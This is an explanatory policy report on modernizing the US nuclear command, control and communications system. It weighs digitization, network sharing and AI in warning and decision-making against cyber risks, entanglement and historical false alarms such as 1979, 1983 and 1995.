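# Is a Digital, AI-Assisted Nuclear Command System Safer or Riskier?

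## How US nuclear command works and who disagrees about its upgrade

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, computers and communication links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its forces. The US version consists of about 250 separate systems, from satellites and radars to aircraft, command centers and radio transmitters. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as a patchwork that the military has added to since the 1950s and last upgraded significantly in the 1980s. The Pentagon is now replacing much of it. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that upkeep and modernization will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

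The new equipment is digital, much of it will share networks with other military systems, and some of it will use artificial intelligence. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces and has overseen NC3 since 2018, expects the upgrade to make the system more reliable and give leaders more time. Many arms-control analysts expect it to create new risks of attack, error and misplaced trust. Who is right depends largely on the part of the system in question.

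### From warning to order

The Pentagon divides NC3 into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. A hypothetical attack warning can illustrate all five.

If Russia launched a missile from a silo, satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) would detect the heat of its engines within minutes. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track it as it coasted over the Arctic. This detection and tracking is called situation monitoring. Officers look for both kinds of evidence, a practice called "dual phenomenology", because a fault that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time. North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian organization, assesses the combined data but does not command US missiles. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice*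 that the United States has kept warning and launching in separate organizations to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

An intercontinental missile may allow 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast may allow only a few minutes. In that time, officials hold a series of conferences over secure lines. They first assess the sensor data. If the evidence grows stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and discuss possible responses. In a final round, they oversee the sending of any order. The president may join from the White House bunker, Air Force One or a flying command post. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment.

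In those minutes, the president can choose from a library of strike options that planners prepared years ahead and STRATCOM can adapt to the crisis. Washington deliberately leaves open when it would use them. It might fire on warning alone, before any warhead has exploded (launch on warning), wait for the first detonations, or wait until the whole first strike is over.

Force direction begins once the president has chosen an option and proved his or her identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command center, working with STRATCOM, turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. The message goes out over several routes at once, including satellites, ordinary radio and an aircraft trailing a long wire antenna, whose very low frequency signal can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already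 hold, and two people must act together to carry out the order. Commanders can recall a bomber but not a missile that has left its silo. Force management is the earlier work of assigning and training the crews and keeping the missile and the receiver in working order.

Cortino and Murphy warn that monitoring, planning and deciding would not stay separate in a real crisis, when leaders would be doing all three at once under time pressure.

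US nuclear command must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use, which is called positive control, and that they never go off without that order, which is called negative control. Only the president can give the order, and although he or she would normally consult advisers, none of them can veto it. The two kinds of control can conflict. If bombing destroys the command centers on the ground, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures, which helps guarantee retaliation but moves authority away from the White House. Permissive action links, the electronic locks on most US warheads, strengthen negative control by keeping out anyone without the code, but they also slow the process down, as their designers intended. Almost any change to NC3, including new software, strengthens one kind of control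 and may weaken the other.

### What the Pentagon is replacing

The main replacement programs cover aircraft, satellites, and their ground stations. The dates below come from Cortino and Murphy, Hays, and the Congressional Research Service.

| Job | In service now | Replacement | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne command post for the president | E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 | E-4C Survivable Airborne Operations Center | Mid to late 2030s |
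| Relaying orders to submarines | E-6B Mercury, a modified Boeing 707 | E-130J Phoenix II | From the late 2020s; the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to fiscal 2038 |
| Detecting launches from space | SBIRS satellites | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites | First launch put back to 2026; polar satellites in 2028 |
| Jam-resistant satellite links | Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites | Evolved Strategic Satcom | By the 2030s |
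| Processing satellite warnings on the ground | Existing ground stations | FORGE, a new ground system | In progress |

The Space Force periodically upgrades its big warning radars but has no comparable plan to replace them. The E-130J will take over only the E-6B's submarine work. The E-6B also lets an airborne crew launch land-based missiles if the control centers on the ground are gone, and in 2025 STRATCOM was still studying what should take over that job. Hays adds that work on the sensors that detect nuclear explosions, most of which ride on GPS satellites, has lagged behind the rest.

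Arguments about "modernization" tend to treat three separable changes as one. The first is digitizing, in which engineers replace an analog part with a digital one that does the same job. A new digital terminal can run conventional code and connect only to what the old one connected to. Digital parts are faster and easier to connect, but they are also exposed to malware.

Another change is joining nuclear systems to wider military networks. The Pentagon's program for this, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, aims to link the sensors, weapons and command posts of every service. It is meant for conventional war, though its tools would also suit NC3. Nuclear and conventional forces have long shared some systems. The jam-resistant satellites in the table are certified for nuclear use but carry mostly conventional traffic. Analysts call such sharing entanglement, and they worry that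 an attack on a shared satellite could look like an attack on the nuclear force. Hays raises a problem with certification that may matter just as much. A nuclear system normally has to pass a strict certification, which shows that it does exactly what its makers intended. The military is fielding large constellations of cheaper satellites that may feed NC3 before anyone has worked out how to certify them.

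Adding AI is another separate step. The Pentagon could digitize all of NC3 without installing any AI, or run a machine-learning program on data from a decades-old radar. So somebody can consistently welcome the new aircraft, dislike the shared networks and reject AI in warning, and a good argument against one of these changes may not apply to the others.

### Old automation and new AI

Nuclear warning has relied on machines from the start. In the 1950s, the SAGE air-defense network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors toward bombers. Later, ballistic missile radars used automatic signal processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered returns, which operators could not do unaided. By the 1970s, satellites were using automated recognition of infrared signatures to distinguish missile plumes from their background. Whether these systems count as "AI" depends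 on the definition, and the definitions in this debate are loose, so three kinds of software need to be distinguished.

In rule-based software, programmers write the instructions themselves. For example, a rule might alert the operator if a heat source is brighter than a certain level and moves along a certain kind of path. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace how the program reached it. Missile-warning systems rely on this kind of program to identify launches and trajectories, and pass the result to human operators for validation, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

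Machine learning works from examples instead. In training, the computer adjusts a vast number of internal values, called parameters, until they capture patterns in the data. It then applies those values to new inputs. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses that although the parameters hold everything the system has learned, a person who inspects them generally cannot turn them back into comprehensible rules. Because the method is statistical, it finds correlations and cannot by itself explain why a conclusion holds. Training also needs data, and nobody has records of a real nuclear missile attack. Horns of a Dilemma (2026), a podcast interview with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, discusses the resulting need for nuclear applications to rely on simulated data.

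Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text, such as a summary of intelligence or a list of options. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* highlights a weakness particular to these models, which is that they can present false content as if it were certain. Older warning programs can also be wrong, but they don't generate persuasive text to support their errors.

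Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once people say which kind of AI they mean. The claim that "AI has been in nuclear command for decades" is true of rule-based programs, but it is little help in deciding whether a language model should brief the president.

### How much AI the system uses now

Lin writes that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists memo reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. The most concrete public example is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and civil government sensors into one picture. Operators previously had to look at separate systems, and they can now assess threats faster. Pathfinder helps people watch the sky, but nothing public suggests that it helps choose a response.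 Hays finds no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

Official statements about AI have changed faster. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said that AI would stay subordinate to human authority and that a human would remain "in the loop", meaning that people must authorize critical actions. In March 2026 STRATCOM described AI as integral to its mission. Before that statement, Mishra and Reiner had already written that the integration of AI was gaining momentum.

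In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as using AI to defend NC3 against cyberattack, but the department was focusing on intelligence analysis, planning, conventional operations and office work. These accounts are compatible because STRATCOM's mission covers much more than warning and launch, so AI can be integral to it without having a role in launch orders. In his 2025 testimony, Cotton also described the use of AI in the nuclear systems themselves as a gap still to be bridged, and asked for the data scientists to do it. AI is probably already used in NC3 to a modest extent, and most of the present dispute is probably about what comes next, though classified programs could make this reading wrong.

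### Where the parties stand

The dispute is older than today's AI. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, held workshops for specialists in nuclear weapons and in AI. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported the results in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Some participants thought AI was too weak to change much, since it seemed unable to do tasks such as finding hidden mobile missiles. Others feared that governments would rely on it and make catastrophic mistakes, or that its reputation alone would frighten a rival into striking first. A third group worried mainly that an enemy would feed the system false data. The last two groups' concerns remain, but the first group's argument is much less convincing now. Hays thinks the NC3 systems entering service will likely still be running in an era of superintelligence,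 meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

STRATCOM and the Air Force present the upgrade as overdue and AI as help for the humans who decide. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Admiral Richard Correll, the current commander, calls the wider nuclear modernization a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort, with AI as one part of it. For the Air Force, Davis (2026) describes the task in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* as keeping current forces operating while fielding their replacements. Frank Calvelli, the Air Force's former head of space acquisition, defended the new warning satellites as an interim step toward a larger network that would be harder to disable.

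A second group of analysts judges each use of AI separately. Lin argues in a set of slides, *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), that adding AI does not necessarily improve or harm an application. He favors tasks where mistakes do little harm and people have time to check the output, such as predicting which part of a missile will fail next. Hays likewise rates maintenance and training simulators as low risk, the automatic rerouting of messages as medium, and both threat assessment by opaque models and launch without human authorization as high. Scharre and Depp see both opportunities and risks and want firmer commitments to human control. Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the effect of AI on stability may change as governments gain experience with it.

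These analysts disagree on some cases. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Hays also sees some value in that, but considers AI advice in a fast-moving crisis a high-risk use because hurried people may treat it as authoritative.

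Critics see the whole project as dangerous. In *Skynet Revisited* (2020), written for the Arms Control Association, Michael Klare argued that automating command would squeeze out human deliberation when it matters most. Zachary Kallenborn made a related case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, emphasizing how easily AI fails in situations unlike its training. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, press for rules among the nuclear powers, since one government's restraint does little to limit another's automated systems.

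A few people at the far end of the debate advocate automated retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster and stealthier missiles may leave a president no time to respond, so a system able to order a planned response would strengthen deterrence. They have won little support. Six years later, Lin wrote that there was still no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch.

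## Is a digital, networked system easier or harder to break?

### The case for replacement

The simplest argument for new equipment is that the old equipment is wearing out. Davis told senators in 2026 that there was "no remaining margin" in the Air Force's older nuclear forces.

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) relays launch orders to Air Force units. Oakes reports in *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* that its core, an IBM Series/1 computer, ran without a break in one place for more than 40 years. In *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, Insinna describes technicians spending hours at a microscope to replace one copper wire in a circuit board that a modern repair shop would throw away. The Air Force hired civilians for this work because its own recruits would need years of training. The system stored data on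 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019, when the Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage. It kept the old computer and did not connect the system to any wider network.

The threats have also changed. Hays points out that engineers designed the basic architecture in the 1960s, before China had weapons that could attack satellites and before Russia was suspected of planning to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Many command centers cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, where a few strikes or one large power failure could affect several at once. Airborne command posts depend on airfields and refueling tankers. If an order can travel through many satellites, radios and aircraft, an enemy has to block all of them to stop it, and a digital network can switch routes faster than an operator can.

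New systems should also be easier to defend from hackers. Congress has ordered a team of senior officers to plan NC3's cyber defense around "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking users and devices after they are inside. The law, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, also calls for detailed activity data from computers and networks. An AI program trained on normal traffic can use this data to flag an odd connection much sooner than a person reading logs. But it can't monitor a 1970s computer that produces no such data, and it may miss an attack unlike anything in its training.

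Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*, worries that modernization will make nuclear weapons more vulnerable, but she accepts part of this argument. She cites a survey of safety-critical software which found that most errors arise at the design stage and cost more to fix the later they are found. A new system is therefore the best chance to build security in.

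### The day 50 missiles went silent

On October 23, 2010, five underground launch centers at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their Minuteman III missiles. The centers share a communication channel and take turns using it to check on the missiles. Borja traces the failure to a single loose circuit card in one center's computer, which made that center transmit out of turn and jam the channel for the others. Crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the fault, and security teams used cameras to confirm that the missiles were still in their silos.

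The Air Force played down the danger. Officials quoted in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) found no sign of sabotage and said that backup systems had kept working. An airborne crew could still have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it.

That answer covers positive control, the assurance that the weapons will work when ordered. Borja's concern is negative control. The ground centers normally send the missiles a continuous signal that blocks launch commands from the air, but they could not send it during the outage. If an impostor had copied and broadcast a valid airborne command, the crews on the ground could not have stopped it. Copying one would have been extremely hard, but the outage left the airborne backup less protected against an unauthorized launch.

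Advocates of modernization can fairly cite the incident as evidence against old hardware. John Noonan, a former missile officer, called it "a very serious reliability issue" in remarks reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. A newer computer might have cut off the faulty center automatically. But the Air Force had also failed to act fully on an earlier investigation, and newer hardware would not have changed that. In 1998, a different loose card in the same type of computer had caused similar trouble, and the Air Force never made some of the changes investigators recommended. In 2011, it spent more than $10 million on repairs and safeguards.

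New equipment can also fail to deliver messages reliably. In 2015 the Pentagon tested FAB-T, a family of digital terminals that connect commanders and aircraft to protected satellites. Borja reports that some nuclear emergency messages never arrived and others arrived corrupted. A year later, failures in the system still prevented realistic tests.

### Why isolation was only partial protection

Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, commander of the squadron that runs SACCS, told Insinna that the system's age made it secure: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." A remote attacker can't connect to a machine that has no outside connection, and few hackers know how to program a Series/1.

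But people still have to repair isolated computers and bring them new data and software, which can let malware in. In 2008 a computer worm reached secret and top-secret Pentagon networks, probably on a USB stick that an authorized user had plugged in. The Pentagon banned the sticks for more than a year. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose computers were not connected to the internet. Floppy disks offer some protection because they hold little data and computers do not run their contents automatically, but Borja notes that the first known ransomware, in 1989, spread by floppy. Insinna found that young Air Force programmers constantly update SACCS's software, so it is less dated than the hardware.

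Borja quotes a Pentagon test report on other decades-old networks, which officials had widely believed were safe because of their age. The testers found later upgrades that were not in the original security plan and could let an attacker in.

Hays, citing a 2018 Chatham House study by Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis, attributes much of the risk to connections between old and new components. An older component may accept any message from connected equipment because its designers assumed that equipment would always be trusted. That assumption no longer holds if engineers replace the equipment with a networked computer. NC3 will contain many connections between old and new components for years, since its replacements arrive one program at a time.

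### More code, more suppliers, more doors

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter it. Digital modernization enlarges the attack surface because each added line of code may contain a mistake, and each added connection may let an intruder reach that mistake remotely.

An adversary can also compromise a system through its suppliers. Commercial chips and software are cheaper than custom ones and often work better. But companies in several countries may have designed, made and assembled a single component, and a malicious feature hidden inside it is almost impossible to detect. According to Borja, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2018 that Air Force Space Command had not followed some supply-chain procedures for FAB-T or for the SBIRS warning satellites. The inspector general warned that an adversary could have exploited these lapses, but Borja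 mentions no actual sabotage.

Nuclear systems are also harder to update than ordinary computers. Crews can't casually take a missile off alert to install a security patch, because war planners may have to give its target to another missile, and they typically schedule such changes 45 days ahead. Known flaws are therefore likely to last longer in nuclear systems. A digital system that can't be patched promptly may have the weaknesses of both old and new equipment.

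In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that testers had used fairly simple tools to take control of new weapon systems and had operated largely undetected. They succeeded partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. The GAO did not name the weapons, but its staff later confirmed that the review included nuclear systems.

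### What an intruder could do

A hacker probably could not simply launch a missile. Borja finds no single weakness that would let an outsider retarget and fire one. Launching requires several codes, the crews do not hold all of them, and the president's code reportedly exists only in physical form. Attacks that fall well short of a launch could still be disastrous.

The *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes several cyber threats. An intruder could disrupt communications so badly that a government could no longer be sure of controlling its weapons. A jammed channel caused this kind of disruption by accident in Wyoming. An attacker with access to several routes might cause it deliberately and time it to coincide with a missile strike.

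An intruder could also feed false data to the warning system and make it show an attack that isn't happening. Borja is particularly concerned about SBIRS, whose software sorts through about 8,000 heat events a year to find around 200 missile launches. Documents released in 2016 showed that testers had found cybersecurity problems in SBIRS and had never completed a full penetration test, in which friendly hackers try to break in. Ground radars provide a check, so a convincing fake would need false data from both the satellites and the radars. That is much harder unless both sets of data pass through the same compromised computer before reaching the people who assess them.

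Undermining officials' confidence in the system may require less access than any other attack. In his book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Herbert Lin imagines an adversary announcing in a crisis that malware has compromised nuclear systems. The claim could be false, but officials would have only minutes or hours to check millions of lines of code. A president who doubts that an order will get through later may feel pressed to give it now. Doubt about whether a warning of an attack is real could instead paralyze the response to a genuine one. Old equipment is also open to this bluff, but it is more believable against a system with many known connections.

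### Complexity, redundancy and testing

A system can fail without an attacker or a broken part. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software registered a disturbance during descent as a landing and shut down the engines. Borja uses the case to show that a system can fail even when every component meets its specification, because nobody foresaw how the components would interact.

Hays describes NC3 as hundreds of interconnected components, from satellites to command posts. Tight links allow a fault to spread before anyone understands it, as happened with the loose card in Wyoming. Hays adds that safeguards are part of this complexity. Layers of fail-safes and automated signals can raise the risk of a mistaken launch under the stress of a crisis.

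Defenders of the new system reply that it will have more backups. How much these help depends on whether they can fail together. Suppose that an order can travel by three routes, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three will fail about once in a thousand attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three routes also run the same software, and it has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that disables them all, the chance of total failure rises to about 1.1 percent, eleven times as high. A fourth route with the same software would only lower it to about 1 percent. The old patchwork of radios and computers had some accidental protection against this, because few of its parts had the same flaws. Designers of a modern network have to build in that variety deliberately, which is harder with standard parts and shared code.

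The military tests its communication links. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that his institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction requires the services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and complete every required step in time. For the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, a 99 percent connection rate over a year counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 percent as unacceptable. The tests include simulated launches, and where possible, real test flights begin with a practice order.

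The peacetime record seems good. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. But he said he could not really explain why the system worked so well, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier through "different kind of pathways". Hayes thinks the testing may give commanders false confidence. The instruction sets no measures for AI reliability or for performance under cyberattack, and each service chooses how to calculate the results. The instruction also deals mostly with whether a valid order gets through, so a high score is little evidence that the system would stop a false one.

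### What official audits have found

By law, the heads of STRATCOM and US Cyber Command must assess every year whether nuclear command could keep working through a cyberattack by Russia, China or another serious opponent. Each must state their level of confidence. Pentagon leaders must also brief Congress every quarter on any intrusions, including thefts of NC3 design information from contractors. These requirements last until the end of 2032, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

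The assessments are classified, but Congress's reaction to the first one was public. Lawmakers ordered the Pentagon to submit a plan for carrying out the assessment's recommendations, with a schedule and resources. They also demanded a concept for defending the system and clear roles for those responsible. *Congress Fears DoD Not Prepared For NC3 Cyber Attacks* (Breaking Defense, 2020) interpreted these demands as a sign of alarm. They suggest at least that the assessment found significant work to do and that responsibilities had been unclear.

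More recent reviews have made little information public. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) has no public version. In January 2026 the same office announced its *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), which will examine whether the Pentagon has reduced the risks to its most exposed NC3 systems, but the office has not published any findings. A separate audit looked at critical Air Force sites in general, and MeriTalk reported in 2026 that staff shortages and poor communication had left some high-risk flaws there unresolved. This is weak evidence about NC3, but the Air Force runs much of NC3 and would draw on the same scarce cyber specialists.

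Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the system is becoming more or less secure, but the public record does show that officials have found problems to fix.

### When an attack on one system looks like an attack on another

Because of entanglement, an enemy could also break NC3 without meaning to start a nuclear war.

In a conventional war between the United States and China over Taiwan, Chinese forces might disable an American communications satellite because US ships and aircraft depend on it. If the satellite also carried nuclear orders, officials in Washington would see part of their nuclear command system go dark without knowing why China did it. A country about to launch a nuclear first strike might begin the same way, so US officials might put bombers on alert and send submarines to sea as a precaution. Chinese officials could detect these moves and wonder whether the United States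 was preparing to strike first. Each side would then have evidence that the other might want a nuclear war, even though neither did.

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this danger "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). The fear has some basis in US policy, since the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review listed attacks on command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Hacking makes the problem worse because malware planted for spying can look much like malware meant for sabotage. An intruder who only wanted to read conventional war plans could seem to be disabling nuclear command.

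Current plans would add more links between nuclear and conventional systems. Lieutenant General James Dawkins, then the Air Force's senior nuclear planner, said in 2020 that the new NC3 and the military's joint command network "must be linked" and that he wanted "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces", Breaking Defense reported. The Pentagon's strategy for the joint network made integration with NC3 one of its five lines of effort, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defense shield, could tighten the connection because it would need early-warning data, and the large US warning radars already serve missile defense. An enemy trying to blind the shield would have a reason to attack sensors that the president also relies on to know whether a nuclear attack is under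 way.

A serious argument on the other side is that sharing satellites may make NC3 harder to break and any attempt to break it more dangerous. A few satellites reserved for nuclear use make easy targets, while hundreds of shared ones are hard to destroy, and the loss of one would cause less alarm. An enemy might also leave shared satellites alone for fear of the response. Much depends on whether the Pentagon keeps a small set of links that work even if the joint network fails. Dawkins called this the "thin line", the communications that must survive "the worst day", and said that planners should "carve out the differences" between nuclear and conventional command. If the thin line comes to rely on shared software or satellites, it will lose its independence from the joint network, and more connections will not make up for that loss.

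### AI hacking and aging encryption

AI has made skilled hacking easier. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software, and NC3's defenders could use such tools too. The side that acts faster on what it finds will benefit most, which puts NC3's defenders at a disadvantage because maintenance on their equipment takes weeks to schedule. AI tools also weaken the old assumption that obscure code is safe because few people understand it.

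Encryption that is secure when engineers install it can become breakable later, as computers improve and researchers find mathematical weaknesses. This is a reason to use equipment whose encryption engineers can replace quickly. A terminal that will serve into the 2050s may outlast several generations of encryption. If its encryption is fixed in hardware, each change requires a visit to every aircraft, submarine and silo with such a terminal.

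## Does AI improve warning and judgment in a nuclear crisis?

### More time or less?

STRATCOM's main argument for AI is that it saves time. Satellites, radars and intelligence agencies collect more data than people can read in a crisis, and software can sort it faster. General Cotton said this would give leaders more "decision space" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, 2024). If a president asked how to carry out a plan, Cotton wanted to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). His successor, Admiral Correll, says AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, which leaves more time to warn leaders (GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*).

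The value of these gains depends on how much of a missile's flight time is left for the decision. A missile from a silo in Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Detection, assessment and the first conferences would take several of those minutes, and an order to retaliate would need several more to reach the silos before the warheads did. By common estimates, that leaves the president about ten minutes, and possibly as few as six, to decide whether to launch on warning. A missile from a submarine near the coast could land in about ten minutes, leaving almost no time to decide.

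AI can shorten only some of these steps. If software cut a four-minute assessment to one minute, the president would gain three minutes, which is a lot when the total is ten. But ground radars can't confirm a launch until the missile has climbed above their horizon, and no software can speed that up. Cotton and Correll hope to save time mainly in the hours or weeks before a launch, when analysts look for signs of preparation and planners draft options.

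The Pentagon is already seeking faster warning software. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a September request for AI that can reduce confusion in missile defense. The request came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) asks for software that combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports and displays the result within five seconds, ideally two. The output would go both to human operators and directly to automated command systems.

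Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that military AI could leave leaders less time to respond in a crisis, even if no country puts it into its nuclear forces. A country's own AI can give its leaders more time by warning them of danger earlier, but a rival's AI can leave them less time by finding targets and planning strikes faster.

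Conventional war is already speeding up. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how US Army units with 20 people and an AI targeting system called Maven matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. If two nuclear powers fought at that pace, either could lose radars and command posts so quickly that its leaders would have little time to work out whether the enemy was targeting their nuclear forces.

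SIPRI also worries about AI that helps find mobile missiles and submarines, because a government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them first. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that the most advanced nuclear powers could still retaliate in the near term, so this pressure would fall mainly on countries with smaller forces, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea. The danger from hurried misjudgment is greatest for the United States and Russia, because both keep missiles ready to launch on warning. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so it would take them longer to launch.

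Correll accepts part of this argument. He warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines", according to Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026). The military wants to keep up with those adversaries. Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at Air Force Global Strike Command, said at the panel TWZ covered that without AI "we're going to lose". That reasoning makes sense for one country, but if every country follows it, all of them may have less time to decide.

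Nobody has measured either effect, since no two nuclear powers have gone through a serious crisis with AI at this scale. SIPRI's argument seems stronger for the days before a launch, when both sides are moving forces and choosing targets. It is weaker for the last half hour, because a rival's AI can't shorten a ballistic missile's flight time. Even then, extra minutes help only if leaders can use them, and Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation.

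### Four false alarms

Past false alarms give a more concrete test of whether better software would help.

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training tape had somehow ended up in a working NORAD computer. Fighter jets and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked with the satellite and radar operators, who saw no missiles.

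Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the training tape as a real attack. A realistic training tape is designed to contain the data that sensors would produce in a real attack, so somebody had to look outside that data to recognize the mistake.

Lin is right about software that receives only the combined picture. But the officers also found their answer in sensor data, by checking the satellites and radars directly. Those readings had not passed through the computer with the tape. A program with its own connection to each sensor could have made the same comparison in seconds, so whether AI would have helped in 1979 depends on where engineers had connected it.

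On June 3, 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers noticed that the numbers made no sense, checked the sensors and found no sign of an attack. NORAD constantly sent out test messages reporting zero missiles, and a failed 46-cent chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. A routine software check for garbled messages, which does not require AI, would probably have caught the fault.

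On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Its sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars had detected no missiles. SIPRI cites the case as evidence that human judgment can prevent a catastrophe.

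Of the four cases, this one best supports using machine learning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false tracks. A program trained on enough examples of sunlit clouds might have rejected the 1983 signal. But the Soviet engineers had not foreseen that alignment of sun, satellite and cloud, so they might have left it out of the training data too. Petrov's point about the number of missiles also relied on his judgment of what an attacker would want, which can't be learned from infrared data.

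On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crew had not received the notice. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before officers established that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

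In the 1995 alarm, the radar worked properly, but people failed to pass on a message. Software might have shortened the alarm by predicting the rocket's path sooner, but a list of announced launches on the operators' screens would have helped at least as much. SIPRI says AI may be good at predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but considers it much less reliable at inferring intentions.

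Some kind of software could have helped in all four cases, but better pattern recognition was clearly needed only in the 1983 alarm. The cases also give too favorable a picture of human judgment, because all four ended safely and so can't show how often officers under the same pressure would make the wrong decision.

### How much to believe an alarm

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without an attack. About 91 percent of its alarms would then be false.

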